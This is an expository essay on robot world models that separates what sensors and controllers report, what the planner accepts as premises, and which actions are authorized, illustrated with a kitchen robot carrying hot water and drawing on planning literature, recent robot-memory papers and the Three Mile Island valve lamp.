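# Separating attested observations, accepted beliefs and authorized actions in a robot's world model

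## Three questions about a robot's records

A robot's world model is the stored account of its surroundings and task that its software uses to choose what to do next. Sensors and motor controllers supply much of its content, programmers enter some beforehand, and the software infers more. When the model contains an entry such as "the door is open", a sensor may have reported it, the planning software may rely on it, and someone may have permitted the robot to go through the door. These are separate facts, and a robot that keeps a single record for all of them can drive into a shut door or go through an open one without permission. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, already distinguished the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and actions from the robot's descriptions of them.

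A one-armed kitchen robot is asked to lift a pot of hot water off the hob and carry it to the sink. Its fingers close on the handle, and the gripper controller returns the message "grasp succeeded". What exactly did the controller report, and when? Does the robot's software now treat the claim that the gripper is holding the pot as true? And may the robot carry the pot across the kitchen?

The controller's message does not answer all three questions. The fingers may have closed on a cloth draped over the handle, in which case the controller has sent its message but the pot is still on the hob. Or the grip may be firm while a child stands between the hob and the sink, in which case the robot is holding the pot but should not carry it.

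Each question has its own term. A proposition is *attested* when an identified source has reported it at a recorded time, whether or not it is true. It is *accepted* when the system provisionally uses it as a premise in planning and inference. An action is *authorized* when a party entitled to permit it has done so, within stated limits, for the present circumstances.

### How a planner keeps its model

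A *proposition* is a statement about the world that is true or false at a given time, such as "the gripper is holding the pot". A *controller* is a program that drives a piece of hardware, in this case the motors in the gripper's fingers, and returns messages about how the movement ended. A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal, such as the pot being in the sink. It needs each action's *preconditions*, the propositions that must be true before the action can work. For example, the gripper must be holding the pot before the arm can carry it.

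In recent work, "world model" mostly means a trained network that predicts what happens next. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, devotes much of its chapter on world models to the architecture and training of such networks. "Predictive model" is a clearer name for them. In the older usage, a world model is a stored collection of statements. This usage goes back to the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey, a battery-powered vehicle with a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes.

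Shakey's planner was STRIPS, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, introduced as a program that searches through possible world models for one in which the goal holds. STRIPS describes every action by its preconditions and its effects. The effects consist of a delete list, the statements that the action makes false or doubtful, and an add list, the statements that it makes true. Suppose that the preconditions of an action *a* follow from the current model *M*. In the simplest case the planner then computes the next model as

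$$M' = (M \setminus D_a) \cup A_a$$

where *D<sub>a</sub>* is the delete list and *A<sub>a</sub>* the add list. For lifting the pot, the preconditions are "the pot is on the hob" and "the gripper is empty". Both go on the delete list, and "the gripper is holding the pot" goes on the add list. The new model satisfies the precondition for carrying, so the planner can attach that action next.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) works through a similar case, in which the robot must fetch a box from the next room. Going through the door replaces the robot's old location in the model with the new room. Pushing the box back through the door then puts both robot and box in the first room, and the goal follows from the model. At this point nothing has moved, and the planner has only produced a series of models of hypothetical worlds, each based on the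 assumption that the action before it had its intended effect.

The planner also assumes that nothing else changed. Nilsson and Fikes chose to name only the relations that an action affects and carry over the rest, because a system that had to prove after every step that each untouched object was still in its place would spend most of its time doing so. In the kitchen, the planner therefore copies "the floor is dry" and "the way to the sink is clear" from model to model until a listed action alters them.

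Both assumptions are reasonable inside a plan. Nilsson and Fikes warned readers to distinguish the operator, which changes a model, from the routine that moves the robot. A problem arises when an expected effect stays in the model after the routine has run, and the software treats it as a record of what happened without checking that the effect occurred.

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX1, the program that carried out the plans. He wrote that a plan's remaining steps will complete the task if the statements they depend on are true in the robot's actual environment and if the actions have the effects listed in their descriptions. PLANEX1 had no direct access to the environment, so it tested whether the statements followed from the model. Fikes traced a run he anticipated, in which the model listed a door as open but the door was shut.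 The test passed, and the robot drove to the door, discovered that it was closed and corrected the model. STRIPS then found a new route through two other doors.

A shut door delays a robot. If "the gripper is holding the pot" is in the model only because the planner predicted that the grasp would work, the arm may move to the sink with the gripper empty, or with the pot hanging by the edge of its handle.

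### Where the statuses run together

TeleoR, a language for programming robotic agents, merges the statuses very compactly. It extends the teleo-reactive programs that Nilsson proposed in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), which are ordered lists of condition-action rules that the robot's software keeps re-examining as conditions change. *TeleoR User Guide* (Clark and Robinson, 2021) describes how a sensor reading becomes a movement. Software outside the agent converts readings into "percepts", which are facts such as `on(block2, block4)`. A thread inside the agent adds each new batch of percepts to a Belief Store and removes those that no longer hold. Clark and Robinson define the facts in this store as what the agent believes about its environment. The agent then finds the first rule whose condition follows from the store and sends that rule's action to the hardware.

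One of their examples has robot arms building towers of numbered blocks. A message adds `holding(arm1, 3)` to the store and removes `on(3, 5)`. The agent re-evaluates its rules and then sends the command `put_on_block(arm1, 4, table1)`. So `holding` is itself a percept. The interpreted reading enters the store as a belief and satisfies a rule, which moves the arm. No step in between checks whether the arm really has the block or whether the action is permitted. A TeleoR program for the kitchen with the rule "if holding the pot, carry it to the sink" would start moving the pot based only on the gripper's percept.

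An agent like this re-evaluates its rules at every update, so if the next batch of percepts lacks `holding`, it drops the current action and tries the grasp again. Clark and Robinson count this recovery from setbacks among the language's main strengths. A false percept causes little more than a wasted movement when the robot is handling wooden blocks, but a robot handling hot water may spill it before the correction arrives.

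The language does allow finer records. The agent can store time-stamped facts that show when a percept entered the Belief Store and when it left. A programmer can also define a relation that requires several percepts to agree, or add a permission to the condition of a rule. TeleoR already prevents an "atomic" procedure from starting until the arms it needs are free, but this check is for sharing hardware among tasks and does not record anyone's consent.

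Classical planning agents also merge report and acceptance. When an action fails or its observed outcome differs from the expected state, the agent replans from the newly observed state, accepting the latest observation without further checks. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) raises a practical objection. Vision-language models, networks that take in images and text and answer in words, can change their predictions drastically from one observation to the next, so a robot that adopts every prediction may do little except replan. The paper proposes a monitor that reacts when predictions contradict the current belief persistently and with high confidence.

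*REBA* (Sridharan, Gelfond and colleagues, 2019) describes an architecture for a robot that finds and moves objects indoors. A probabilistic part deals with noisy sensing, and a logical part makes the larger plans. When a statement becomes highly likely, with a probability above 0.9 for instance, it passes to the logical part, which from then on treats it as completely certain. This threshold separates evidence from premises, but the logical part does not keep the remaining doubt, so later steps of the plan treat a statement that scored 0.91 the same as one that scored 0.999.

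Other records treat a finished action as a successful one. The documentation collected in *Shakey the Robot* warned programmers that an activity could "settle" without having succeeded. For example, a forward roll also settles when the robot bumps into an obstacle on the way. In *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025), which describes a planner for software tasks such as reading data files, each action's code updates the execution state, and a separate function tests whether the action had the expected effect. Without that function, the state would contain only the updates made by the actions' own code.

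REALM, described in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), keeps such entries apart by storing a history of world states in which prediction, observation and promotion are separate events. Promotion makes a predicted state the basis for the next instruction. The developers report that all 98 tests in their archived integration suite passed. Their final validation follows the links between five successive states and reconstructs each earlier one exactly. This is evidence that the history is intact, but it does not show whether the predicted states matched a real room.

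### Propositions and actions

Authorization gets lost in a different way from the rest, because the planner checks only whether an action can work. In Fikes, Hart and Nilsson's terms, an action's operator is "applicable" when its precondition holds in the model. The planner may then use it, whether or not the people in the kitchen want hot water carried past a child. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make physical robots trustworthy, distinguishes the action proposals that a learned model generates from the authorized actions that the rest of the system carries out. It adds that dependable control cannot establish whether an objective was authorized.

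Attestation and acceptance apply to propositions, such as "the gripper is holding the pot", while authorization applies to actions, such as "carry the pot to the sink". Nobody can permit a proposition, and no system can accept an action as a premise, because an action is neither true nor false. Part of the confusion comes from treating permission as another fact about the pot.

A programmer can turn a permission into a proposition, such as "the cook has allowed the robot to carry the pot", and list it among the preconditions. This is often sensible, but the proposition then needs a source and a reason for accepting it, like any other. The speech recognizer may have transcribed the cook's words incorrectly, or the cook may have meant a different pot. What the robot has accepted about its permissions can differ from what the cook has permitted, just as its model of the kitchen can differ from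 the kitchen.

### Eight combinations

Let *p* be "the gripper is holding the pot". Every combination of the statuses can occur.

| *p* attested? | *p* accepted? | Action authorized? | Kitchen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The controller returns "grasp succeeded", the wrist sensor registers the pot's weight, and the way is clear. The robot may carry the pot to the sink. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The grasp is equally good, but a child stands in front of the sink. The robot may not carry the pot there. |
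| Yes | No | Yes | The controller returns "grasp succeeded", but the wrist sensor registers no added weight, so the system withholds *p*. The robot may stop its arm. |
| Yes | No | No | The controller and the wrist sensor conflict in the same way. The robot may not set off for the sink. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The controller's message gets lost. The system infers *p* because the camera shows the pot rising with the hand and the wrist sensor registers its weight. The robot may carry the pot. |
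| No | Yes | No | The planner enters *p* as the expected effect of the grasp before any message arrives. The household's rule for hot liquids demands a confirmed grasp, so the robot may not carry the pot yet. |
| No | No | Yes | The fingers are still closing and no message has come. The robot may turn its camera towards the handle. |
| No | No | No | The fingers are still closing and no message has come. The robot may not raise its arm. |

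"Not accepted" covers both a system that withholds judgment on *p* and one that rejects it. All eight cases are possible, so no status implies another, and any two together do not determine the third.

Robots commonly accept propositions that have not been attested, and this is often harmless. Besides inferences like the one from the camera and the wrist sensor, a robot needs defaults, which are propositions it accepts unless it has evidence against them. Sridharan and colleagues' robot heads for the main library to fetch a textbook because textbooks are usually there, before any sensor has located this one. The kitchen robot may likewise assume that the sink is empty when it plans.

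Stopping is the clearest example of an action that the robot may take even when the system does not accept *p*. Doubt about the grasp is a reason to halt the arm, so permission to halt should not depend on settling that doubt. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that an immediate stop can itself be dangerous when a robot is bearing a load.

There is no column for truth, because no status guarantees that an entry is true. *Ego2World* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated kitchen built from cooking videos. The simulator keeps a graph of the world's actual state, and the agent keeps a separate graph of its beliefs. If the agent writes the desired state into its own graph, neither the simulated kitchen nor the agent's score changes. The experimenters can compare the two graphs, but in a real kitchen nobody has a graph of the actual state, and the robot can test its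 entries only against further reports.

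## What a sensor or controller report establishes

When the gripper controller returns "grasp succeeded", the robot's software can record that the controller sent this message, whatever has happened to the pot. Such a record is an *attestation*, and it has the form "source *s* reported proposition *p* at time *t* by channel *c*":

$$\mathrm{reported}(s, p, t, c)$$

Here *s* is the gripper controller, *p* is the content of its message, *t* is the time it sent the message, and *c* is the link that carried it to the planner. Recording the source lets a technician who later finds a fault in this controller look up everything it reported. The time shows whether the message belongs to this grasp or the one before. The channel matters when the controller worked properly but the link delayed, repeated or garbled its messages.

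Suppose the fingers have closed on the cloth over the handle, and ten seconds later the camera shows the pot still on the hob. The software should stop relying on *p*, but it has no reason to delete the attestation, because the controller did send that message at that moment. After a spill, an engineer can read the attestations to see what information the robot had. An attestation can itself be wrong, for instance if a clock was off or another program imitated the controller, but that is a different fault from a false *p*.

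Most of the difficulty lies in *p*. A controller's message is short, and a programmer can easily write down more than the hardware measured.

### From a voltage to "the gripper is holding the pot"

The robot's wrist sensor contains strain gauges, thin strips whose electrical resistance changes when the metal under them bends. If the output voltage rises by two millivolts as the arm lifts, a calibration table converts this rise into a *reading* of 20 newtons, the weight of about two kilograms. The conversion is reliable only if the calibration still holds and heat from the hob has not shifted the sensor's zero point.

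A program then compares the reading with a threshold, perhaps 10 newtons, and issues a *detection* that there is a load on the wrist. This assumes that only a lifted object can pull that hard, which is false if the gripper has hooked the grate of the hob. Finally, the software turns the detection into the *proposition* "the gripper is holding the pot". This assumes that the load is the pot and not the pan beside it, and that the fingers are gripping the handle and not just propping it up. If the software keeps only the proposition, nobody can tell afterwards which assumption failed.

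*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes errors passing up such a chain on a real robot arm. In its system, a language model chooses the robot's actions one at a time, and the system estimates where objects are from depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view. The depth images had gaps and unreliable patches. Enhancement software improved the images, but errors still passed into the estimated poses, which were often too poor for consistent grasping. A pose is a short list of numbers in the same format whether the depth data behind it are good or bad.

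Sridharan and colleagues write one step of the chain as an explicit rule. Their robot can test whether a book is in the grid cell where the robot is standing, but it cannot directly observe that the book is in the library. Under the rule, the robot has observed the book in a room if it has observed the book in a cell of that room. The designer lists which cells belong to which room. A mistake in that list would make the robot record a correctly sighted book in the wrong room, but someone can inspect the list.

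### Four things "success" can mean

A controller may return "success" on very different grounds.

| What the controller reports | What it has to go on | How the pot can still be on the hob |
|---|---|---|
| Command received | The instruction to close the gripper arrived. | The motors have jammed. |
| Motion finished | The fingers have stopped moving. | They closed on air beside the handle. |
| Internal threshold met | The motor current or the gap between the fingers is in the range that the programmer set for a grasp. | The fingers closed on the cloth. |
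| Effect in the world observed | A camera or the wrist sensor registers the pot rising with the hand. | The software mistook the pan for the pot. |

The programmer can't tell from the word "success" which row applies, so they have to check the controller's documentation or code and record the narrower proposition. "The finger gap was 2 cm when the motors stopped" claims less than "grasp succeeded", but it will still be correct if the fingers turn out to be holding a cloth. Even the last row is only a report, and it relies on its own chain of assumptions to link the measured light or force to the proposition.

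In one configuration of OpenETA, the software that Chen and colleagues released, the tool for moving the gripper returns a measurement of this kind. It gives the width of the finger opening, which the language model can use to check whether the gripper holds something. Chen and colleagues do not count a tool's report of "success" as success in the task. In 400 runs on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, they counted a success only when the simulator reported one, which happened in 56 runs. Another 24 runs ended with a status report from the agent but no report of success from the simulator, and they counted these as failures.

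### Observations and actions in REBA

REBA, the architecture of Sridharan and colleagues, uses different notation for reports than for the state. The entry `obs(rob1, loc(tb1), office, true, 0)` records that robot `rob1` observed textbook `tb1` in the office at step 0. With `false` in the fourth place, it would record that the robot observed that the book was not there. The entry `hpd(move(rob1, kitchen), 1)` records that the robot's move to the kitchen happened at step 1. The program describes the state with a third form, `val`, which gives the value that something has at a given step.

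An `obs` entry contains a source, a proposition and a time. It has no field for the channel, and its source is the whole robot, so it does not show whether the camera or the laser scanner produced the observation. The entry also comes only after the probabilistic part of REBA has processed the sensor data and committed to a result.

The logic also keeps planned actions out of the history. REBA uses the relation `occurs` for both planned and executed actions, but it reserves `hpd` for actions that the robot has executed. One rule derives `occurs` from `hpd`, and no rule derives `hpd` from `occurs`, so planning a grasp cannot add a grasp to the history.

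However, `hpd` is a strong claim. Sridharan and colleagues describe it as the record of a successful execution, and the robot's model includes a law that grasping an object puts it in the hand. If a programmer writes `hpd(grasp(rob1, pot), 4)` whenever the controller returns "motion finished", the program will conclude that the robot is holding the pot at step 5. The notation separates actions from states, but the programmer still has to decide which controller messages justify an `hpd` entry.

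A "reality check" rules out any account in which a state value differs from what the robot observed at the same step. For example, the program might initially assume that textbooks are in the main library, but at step 1 the robot observes that `tb1` is not there. Nothing has moved the book, so it could not have been there at step 0 either. The program therefore drops its assumption and places the book in the auxiliary library at both steps. This changes the `val` entries but not the `obs` entry.

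REBA's logical part records attestation and acceptance in different forms, but it accepts whatever has been attested, even when that conflicts with the robot's other beliefs. If the robot overlooked the book on a crowded shelf, the program will keep the mistaken observation and send the robot to the auxiliary library.

### No report and a report of absence

A camera that has detected no child in front of the sink differs from one that has sent nothing. REBA distinguishes these cases by giving test results three possible values. The result of testing whether an object is in a cell is *undetermined* until the robot runs the test from inside that cell, and then becomes *true* or *false*. The result for a whole room stays undetermined until the robot has tested every cell or found the object. The robot can therefore conclude that a book is not in the library only after getting a negative result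 from every cell of the library or seeing the book in another room.

Software that stores only positive detections can't distinguish between observing an area with nobody in it and failing to observe the area. An empty list of detected children may mean that the camera covered the area and no children were detected, that it was pointing at the ceiling, or that its cable had come loose. The robot needs an explicit record that a working sensor covered the floor in front of the sink at a certain time and detected nobody.

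A missing reply from a controller is ambiguous in the same way. If the gripper does not respond within the time limit, the command may never have arrived, or the fingers may have closed and the reply been lost. Chen and colleagues treat a timeout as a sign that the action may have taken effect. Their software must then query the state or take a new observation before retrying, because repeating the command could carry out the action twice. When it checks whether an object is attached to the gripper, an unknown result never counts as a pass.

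Chen and colleagues met the same problem in their own scoring. Three of the 400 simulated runs have no complete result because the software's connection to the simulator expired after about half an hour. They counted these runs as failures in the total but labelled them separately as infrastructure faults. The success rate is 14.0% with these runs and 14.1% without them, so the choice makes little difference here. It would matter more for a robot that often lost contact with its camera.

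### What the robot saw and what it was told

A household robot also hears from people about things it cannot see. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents ObsMem, a memory system that stores what the robot is told differently from what it observes. Each event comes with a list of observers, and it enters the robot's memory only if the robot is on that list. If a resident tells the robot that the laptop is on the sofa, ObsMem records an observed event, that the resident said this, and a reported claim, that the laptop is on the sofa. If the robot puts the laptop there itself, ObsMem stores an observed event and a state entry, `laptop.location=sofa`.

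ObsMem never overwrites the events. The state entries form a history for each object, with the latest value as the current one, so the robot can also answer where the laptop was before someone moved it. Fixed rules then attach a label to each value:

- *fresh*, if the robot observed it and no event since then could have changed it;
- *stale*, if one such event has happened, or if the robot knows the value only from a report;
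- *uncertain*, if many such events have happened, or somewhat fewer but with several people involved;
- *contradicted*, if there is evidence against it.

If Bob enters the room while the robot is elsewhere, the laptop's location can change from fresh to uncertain without any new report about the laptop.

Zhang and colleagues tested ObsMem on WorldLines, their own benchmark set in simulated homes. A language model invents several days of conversations, chores and device settings, and a conventional program checks that each action is possible before updating the simulated home. The benchmark contains 310 questions about past events and states and 21 planning tasks, which need 7.6 actions on average. A system may use only what the robot could have witnessed before a cutoff time. In one example, Bob's weekend coffee routine is set to 08:30. One night he mistakenly sets the timer to 04:00, and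 the robot corrects it to 07:00. When asked for the mistaken time, the text-based memory Mem0 gave 08:30, while ObsMem gave 04:00.

Over all 310 questions, ObsMem scored 0.713 out of 1 for answer quality, against 0.575 for A-mem, the best of four other memory systems. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with the majority of human graders on 87.5% of a sample of 80. ObsMem's advantage was larger in finding the exact events behind an answer, where it retrieved 54% against 38% for Mem0, the next best. On the planning tasks it scored 0.684 against 0.542. A-mem was slightly better on questions about time.

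These results favour structured records over plain text, but they provide less evidence about separating what the robot saw from what it was told. On a smaller set of 62 questions, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of ObsMem one at a time. The score fell from 0.699 to 0.651 without the reliability labels and to 0.435 without the component that selects evidence. The labels mattered most for states that were hidden from the robot until it observed them, where the score fell from 0.278 to zero, but there were only six such questions. No test removed only the distinction between observed and reported records. The simulation also has no perception errors, so whatever the robot observed was true at the time, whereas in a real kitchen the camera could be wrong about the laptop when Bob is right.

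### Authentic and accurate reports

A report is *authentic* if it comes from the source it appears to come from, and *accurate* if its *p* is true. If Bob sincerely tells the robot that the laptop is on the sofa after his daughter has taken it upstairs, his report is authentic but inaccurate. If a voice on the television says the same words while the laptop is on the sofa, the sentence is accurate but isn't a report from Bob.

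In ETA, the language model proposes a command, and a program called the host, which the model cannot modify, checks the command and sends it to the robot or simulator. To establish authenticity, the host requires a "host-attested" receipt before it accepts a verdict that the task has succeeded or ended. The receipt's issuing authority, execution and session identifiers, and particular simulator or robot must all match the current call. The host therefore rejects a success message left over from the previous attempt or sent by another simulator running in parallel. The model's own statement that the task is complete does not count as a receipt.

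The receipt establishes where a report came from and on what occasion. In a simulator, it is also nearly enough to establish that the report is accurate, because the simulator computes the result from the exact positions of the simulated objects. Chen and colleagues note that on a physical robot, judging task completion often depends on sensors, checking models or human judgment. Any of these can be mistaken, so a report with a valid receipt can still be wrong.

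The paper claims only what can be seen in its own recordings of a real arm. One video shows the arm carrying a sponge to a tray and putting it down. Another shows it grasping and moving a bell pepper, but the camera angle does not establish that the pepper ended up in the basket, so the paper does not claim that it did. It derives no success rate from either recording.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

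On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. It opened as intended when the pressure rose and should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had fallen. Instead, it stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and cooling water drained out through it.

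The control room had an indicator lamp for this valve. The President's Commission on the accident found that the lamp showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators took the lamp to mean that the valve was shut.

The lamp's report was authentic, and it was accurate as far as it went, because the control system had sent the signal. In the table of controller messages it would rank even below "command received", because it depended only on the command being sent, not on anything at the valve. The operators accepted "the valve is closed", which no instrument had reported, and attributed it to the lamp.

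The plant's owners had installed the lamp because the same valve had stuck open in an incident a year earlier, but the lamp could not show whether the valve had moved as commanded.

The President's Commission described the lamp as contributing to the operators' confusion, but the lamp was not the only cause of the damage. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were replacing the lost water. The operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100 because the water level in the pressurizer was high and their training had taught them to keep the pressurizer from filling up. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that logged them ran over two hours behind. An operator also missed two lamps that correctly showed closed valves on the emergency lines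 to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one lamp, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

Afterwards the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to show the position of these valves in the control room, as its *Task II.D: Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records. A position indicator can fail too, so under one plant's operating limits, staff who cannot restore a relief valve's indicator within 48 hours must shut a second valve that blocks the same line.

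## When the system should accept a report as true

At Three Mile Island, the operators accepted a proposition that no instrument had reported. A robot's software usually does have a report, and needs a rule for deciding whether to accept it. For example, when the gripper controller reports that the gripper is holding the pot, the rule determines whether the planner may treat that as true.

### Acceptance and degree of belief

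In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished a passive feeling of belief from an active policy of acceptance, though everyday speech calls both "belief". To accept that *p*, as *Mind and Supermind* quotes him, is to include *p* "among one's premisses for deciding what to do or think" in a particular context. Belief comes in degrees and people cannot simply choose it, whereas acceptance is voluntary and all or nothing. A juror may feel fairly sure that the defendant is guilty and still vote to acquit, because the evidence falls short of what the court requires.

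A robot's software can hold counterparts of belief and acceptance. The counterpart of belief is a probability, which a formula raises or lowers with each report. The counterpart of acceptance is an entry that the planner may use as a premise. The software adds or removes this entry only when a human-written rule requires it.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, added that practical pressures can make it reasonable for an agent to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. When the kitchen robot plans its grip, it may accept that the handle is hot, although its sensors make this only 30% likely, because using a padded grip has little downside. When the cook asks whether the handle is hot, the robot should not base its answer on that premise. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, uses the same distinction between acceptance and belief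 to explain cases in which people seem to have moral or practical reasons to believe something against the evidence. She suggests that these reasons bear on acceptance.

Bratman also distinguished acceptance from supposition and pretence. The expected effects in a STRIPS plan are suppositions, which the planner drops if the plan cannot reach the goal. A robot that accepts "the gripper is holding the pot" relies on it when moving the arm.

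### What one success report is worth

Suppose that 70% of the robot's grasps on this kind of handle hold. The controller reports success in 95% of the good grasps and in 10% of the failed ones. Let *H* mean that the gripper is holding the pot and *R* that the controller has reported success. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(H \mid R) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.70}{0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.10 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.665}{0.695} \approx 0.957$$

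Out of 1,000 grasps, 700 hold, and the controller reports success in 665 of them. It also reports success in 30 of the 300 failures. That makes 695 success reports, of which 30 are false.

The result depends on the prior as much as on the controller. If a cloth hangs over the handle and only 30% of such grasps hold, the same message raises the probability to just 0.80. With a prior of 0.70, a "failed" message would lower the probability to 0.11. It would not fall to zero because the controller reports one good grasp in 20 as failed.

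A second success report would raise the probability from 0.957 to 0.995 if its errors were independent of the first report's errors. But if the controller has measured the same finger gap again, with the fingers still closed on the cloth, the second report adds almost nothing and the probability should stay near 0.957. Software that multiplies the two reports together as if they were independent will still arrive at 0.995.

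None of this arithmetic tells the software whether to accept *H*. For that it needs a further rule.

### Thresholds and the lottery paradox

The simplest rule is to accept every proposition whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.95. REBA used such a rule, with 0.9 as an example. The threshold should depend on how serious an error would be. Even with a well-chosen threshold, two propositions can each exceed it when their conjunction does not.

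Divide the kitchen floor into 100 cells and suppose that each is clear with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Every cell passes the threshold, so the software accepts "cell 1 is clear", "cell 2 is clear" and so on up to 100. A planner combines its premises freely, so it may now conclude that the whole floor is clear. The probability of that is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The robot has accepted 100 propositions that are each nearly certain, and from them it has derived one that is probably false. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, after a version with raffle tickets. In a draw with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Anyone who accepts that each ticket will lose, and combines these beliefs, must conclude that no ticket will win.

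If the threshold is raised, the same problem appears on larger floors. At 0.9999 per cell, the 100-cell floor is clear with probability 0.99, but for a warehouse with 10,000 such cells the probability is back to 0.37. Forbidding the planner to combine premises would remove the paradox, but the planner would lose most of its usefulness. Cohen held that people who accept some premises also accept the conclusions they see follow from them, and a planner works the same way.

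A more practical remedy is to test the conjunction that the plan will use. If the route to the sink crosses 12 cells, the probability that all of them are clear is 0.89. This is below a threshold of 0.95, so the robot can look again before it sets off. This calculation also assumes independence. If the errors share a cause, such as steam on the camera lens, the probability that the whole floor is clear could be as high as 0.99. If the robot knows that exactly one cell is blocked but not which, that probability is zero, as with the raffle.

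### The case for accepting nothing

The paradox arises only because the software turned probabilities into premises, so one could object that it should never do so. The standard form of this proposal is planning under partial observability. Rens, in *A Stochastic Belief Change Framework with an Observation Stream*, describes its usual model, the partially observable Markov decision process. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions and the observations. It gives the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s'*) that action *a* turns state *s* into *s'*, the probability *O*(*a*, *z*, *s'*) of then observing *z*, and a reward for each action in each state. The robot keeps a probability *b*(*s*) for every state and updates it after each step:

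$$b'(s') = \frac{O(a,z,s')\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(z \mid a,b)}$$

For the pot, the sum is the 0.70 chance that the grasp holds, *O* is the 0.95 chance of a success report, and the divisor is 0.695, so the formula again yields 0.957. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected reward, with later rewards discounted. It keeps the 4.3% doubt through every later step and never accepts that the gripper is holding the pot. It glances at the handle if doing so would improve its expected reward enough.

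One argument for accepting reports as true is that planning over probabilities can take too much computation. A floor of 100 cells, each clear or blocked, has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the planner would have to consider how each action changes the probabilities of all of them. Bratman (1999), in the reprinted version of his essay, starts from agents with serious resource limits, whose earlier plans narrow down the options they need to consider. Treating "the floor by the hob is dry" as settled similarly reduces what a robot has to consider. How much a robot needs this depends on its hardware and planning algorithm. Approximate methods already plan over probabilities in many problems of moderate size, and a designer who can use one has less need for definite premises.

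Answering people and auditing failures are weaker reasons to store accepted propositions. A cook who asks "have you got it?" wants a yes or no, and a household rule may require a confirmed grasp, but the software could produce that answer from the probability when asked, without storing an accepted proposition. After a spill, an engineer will want to know which premises the robot's plan depended on, and a record of accepted premises would list them. A log of probabilities and actions would contain more information about the robot's uncertainty, but the engineer would have to rerun the planner to find out which probabilities mattered.

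A deeper difficulty with the objection is that the probabilities also rest on premises. The robot computed 0.957 by assuming that the controller's false alarm rate is 10% and that the grasp either held or failed. A pot hanging by the edge of its handle fits neither description. People with vague degrees of belief must likewise settle on a precise probability to make a decision, and Lennertz argues in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* that doing so amounts to accepting a proposition about probabilities. *Subjective Probability and Acceptance* goes further and argues that any viable Bayesian decision theory needs a concept of acceptance that cannot be defined in terms of probability.

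In his probabilistic framework, Rens similarly treats each observation as certainly true for an expected lifetime, after which it becomes a default assumption that newer evidence can override. "It is raining in Cape Town", for instance, might last four hours. The expected lifetime is an average over the possible states, so it can mislead. Suppose that "the way to the sink is clear" stays true for ten minutes in an empty kitchen but only two seconds if a child is there. With a 10% chance of a child, the average is about nine minutes, which is far too long when a child is there, the case that matters.

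A robot has to accept some propositions, but this doesn't settle whether it should accept that the gripper is holding the pot. The best argument for accepting it is the practical one about planning, which gives no reason to delete the 0.957. The software can store the number with the accepted proposition and return to it when a new step, such as carrying hot water past a person, makes the remaining doubt important.

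### Ranking the sources

Applying a threshold requires a probability, but often the software has only a few conflicting reports and some information about which sources are more reliable.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEPM*, give a rule for teams of language-model agents that share a record of their task. Every piece of evidence has a value, a source, a time, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a place in a ranking of authority. The official state of the environment ranks highest, followed by a tool's observation, a verified file or other product of the work, and an agent's own inference. The software then proceeds as follows:

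1. It drops all evidence with a confidence below 0.70. If nothing remains, the question stays open and the software requests an observation.
2. It keeps only the evidence from the highest rank available.
3. If this evidence agrees, the software accepts the value.
4. If one source has contradicted itself, the latest observation counts. If different sources conflict, the software requests a new observation.

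Suppose the gripper controller reports a successful grasp of the pot with confidence 0.9, while the wrist sensor registers no added weight, with confidence 0.8. Both are tool observations, so the software withholds judgment on *p*, the claim that the pot is in the gripper, and turns the camera to the handle. The controller's higher confidence doesn't settle the conflict, because the software uses confidence only to decide which evidence is eligible. If a language model has also inferred *p* with confidence 0.99, that has no effect, because an agent's inference alone can never establish a fact about the outside world.

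That last restriction suits a robot well because it keeps a fluent guess from outranking a measurement. But the top rank has no clear equivalent in a real kitchen, where the software has no official state to query. Liu and colleagues tested the system on text, web and office tasks, including 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. The full system completed 89.6% of the household tasks, compared with 86.6% without the component that contains this rule, a difference of four tasks in a single run. That component also compares the agents' goals and plans, so the ranking may account for only part of the difference.

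Hunter and Delgrande (2014), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, handle conflicts across a whole history of actions and observations. For each observation, their method works backwards to find the starting states from which the recorded actions could have led to it. If some starting state fits all the observations, the agent revises its beliefs about the start and then recomputes everything that followed. In their example, someone dips what they believe is litmus paper into a beaker, and the paper stays white. They conclude that it was never litmus paper, and they still don't know whether the liquid is an acid.

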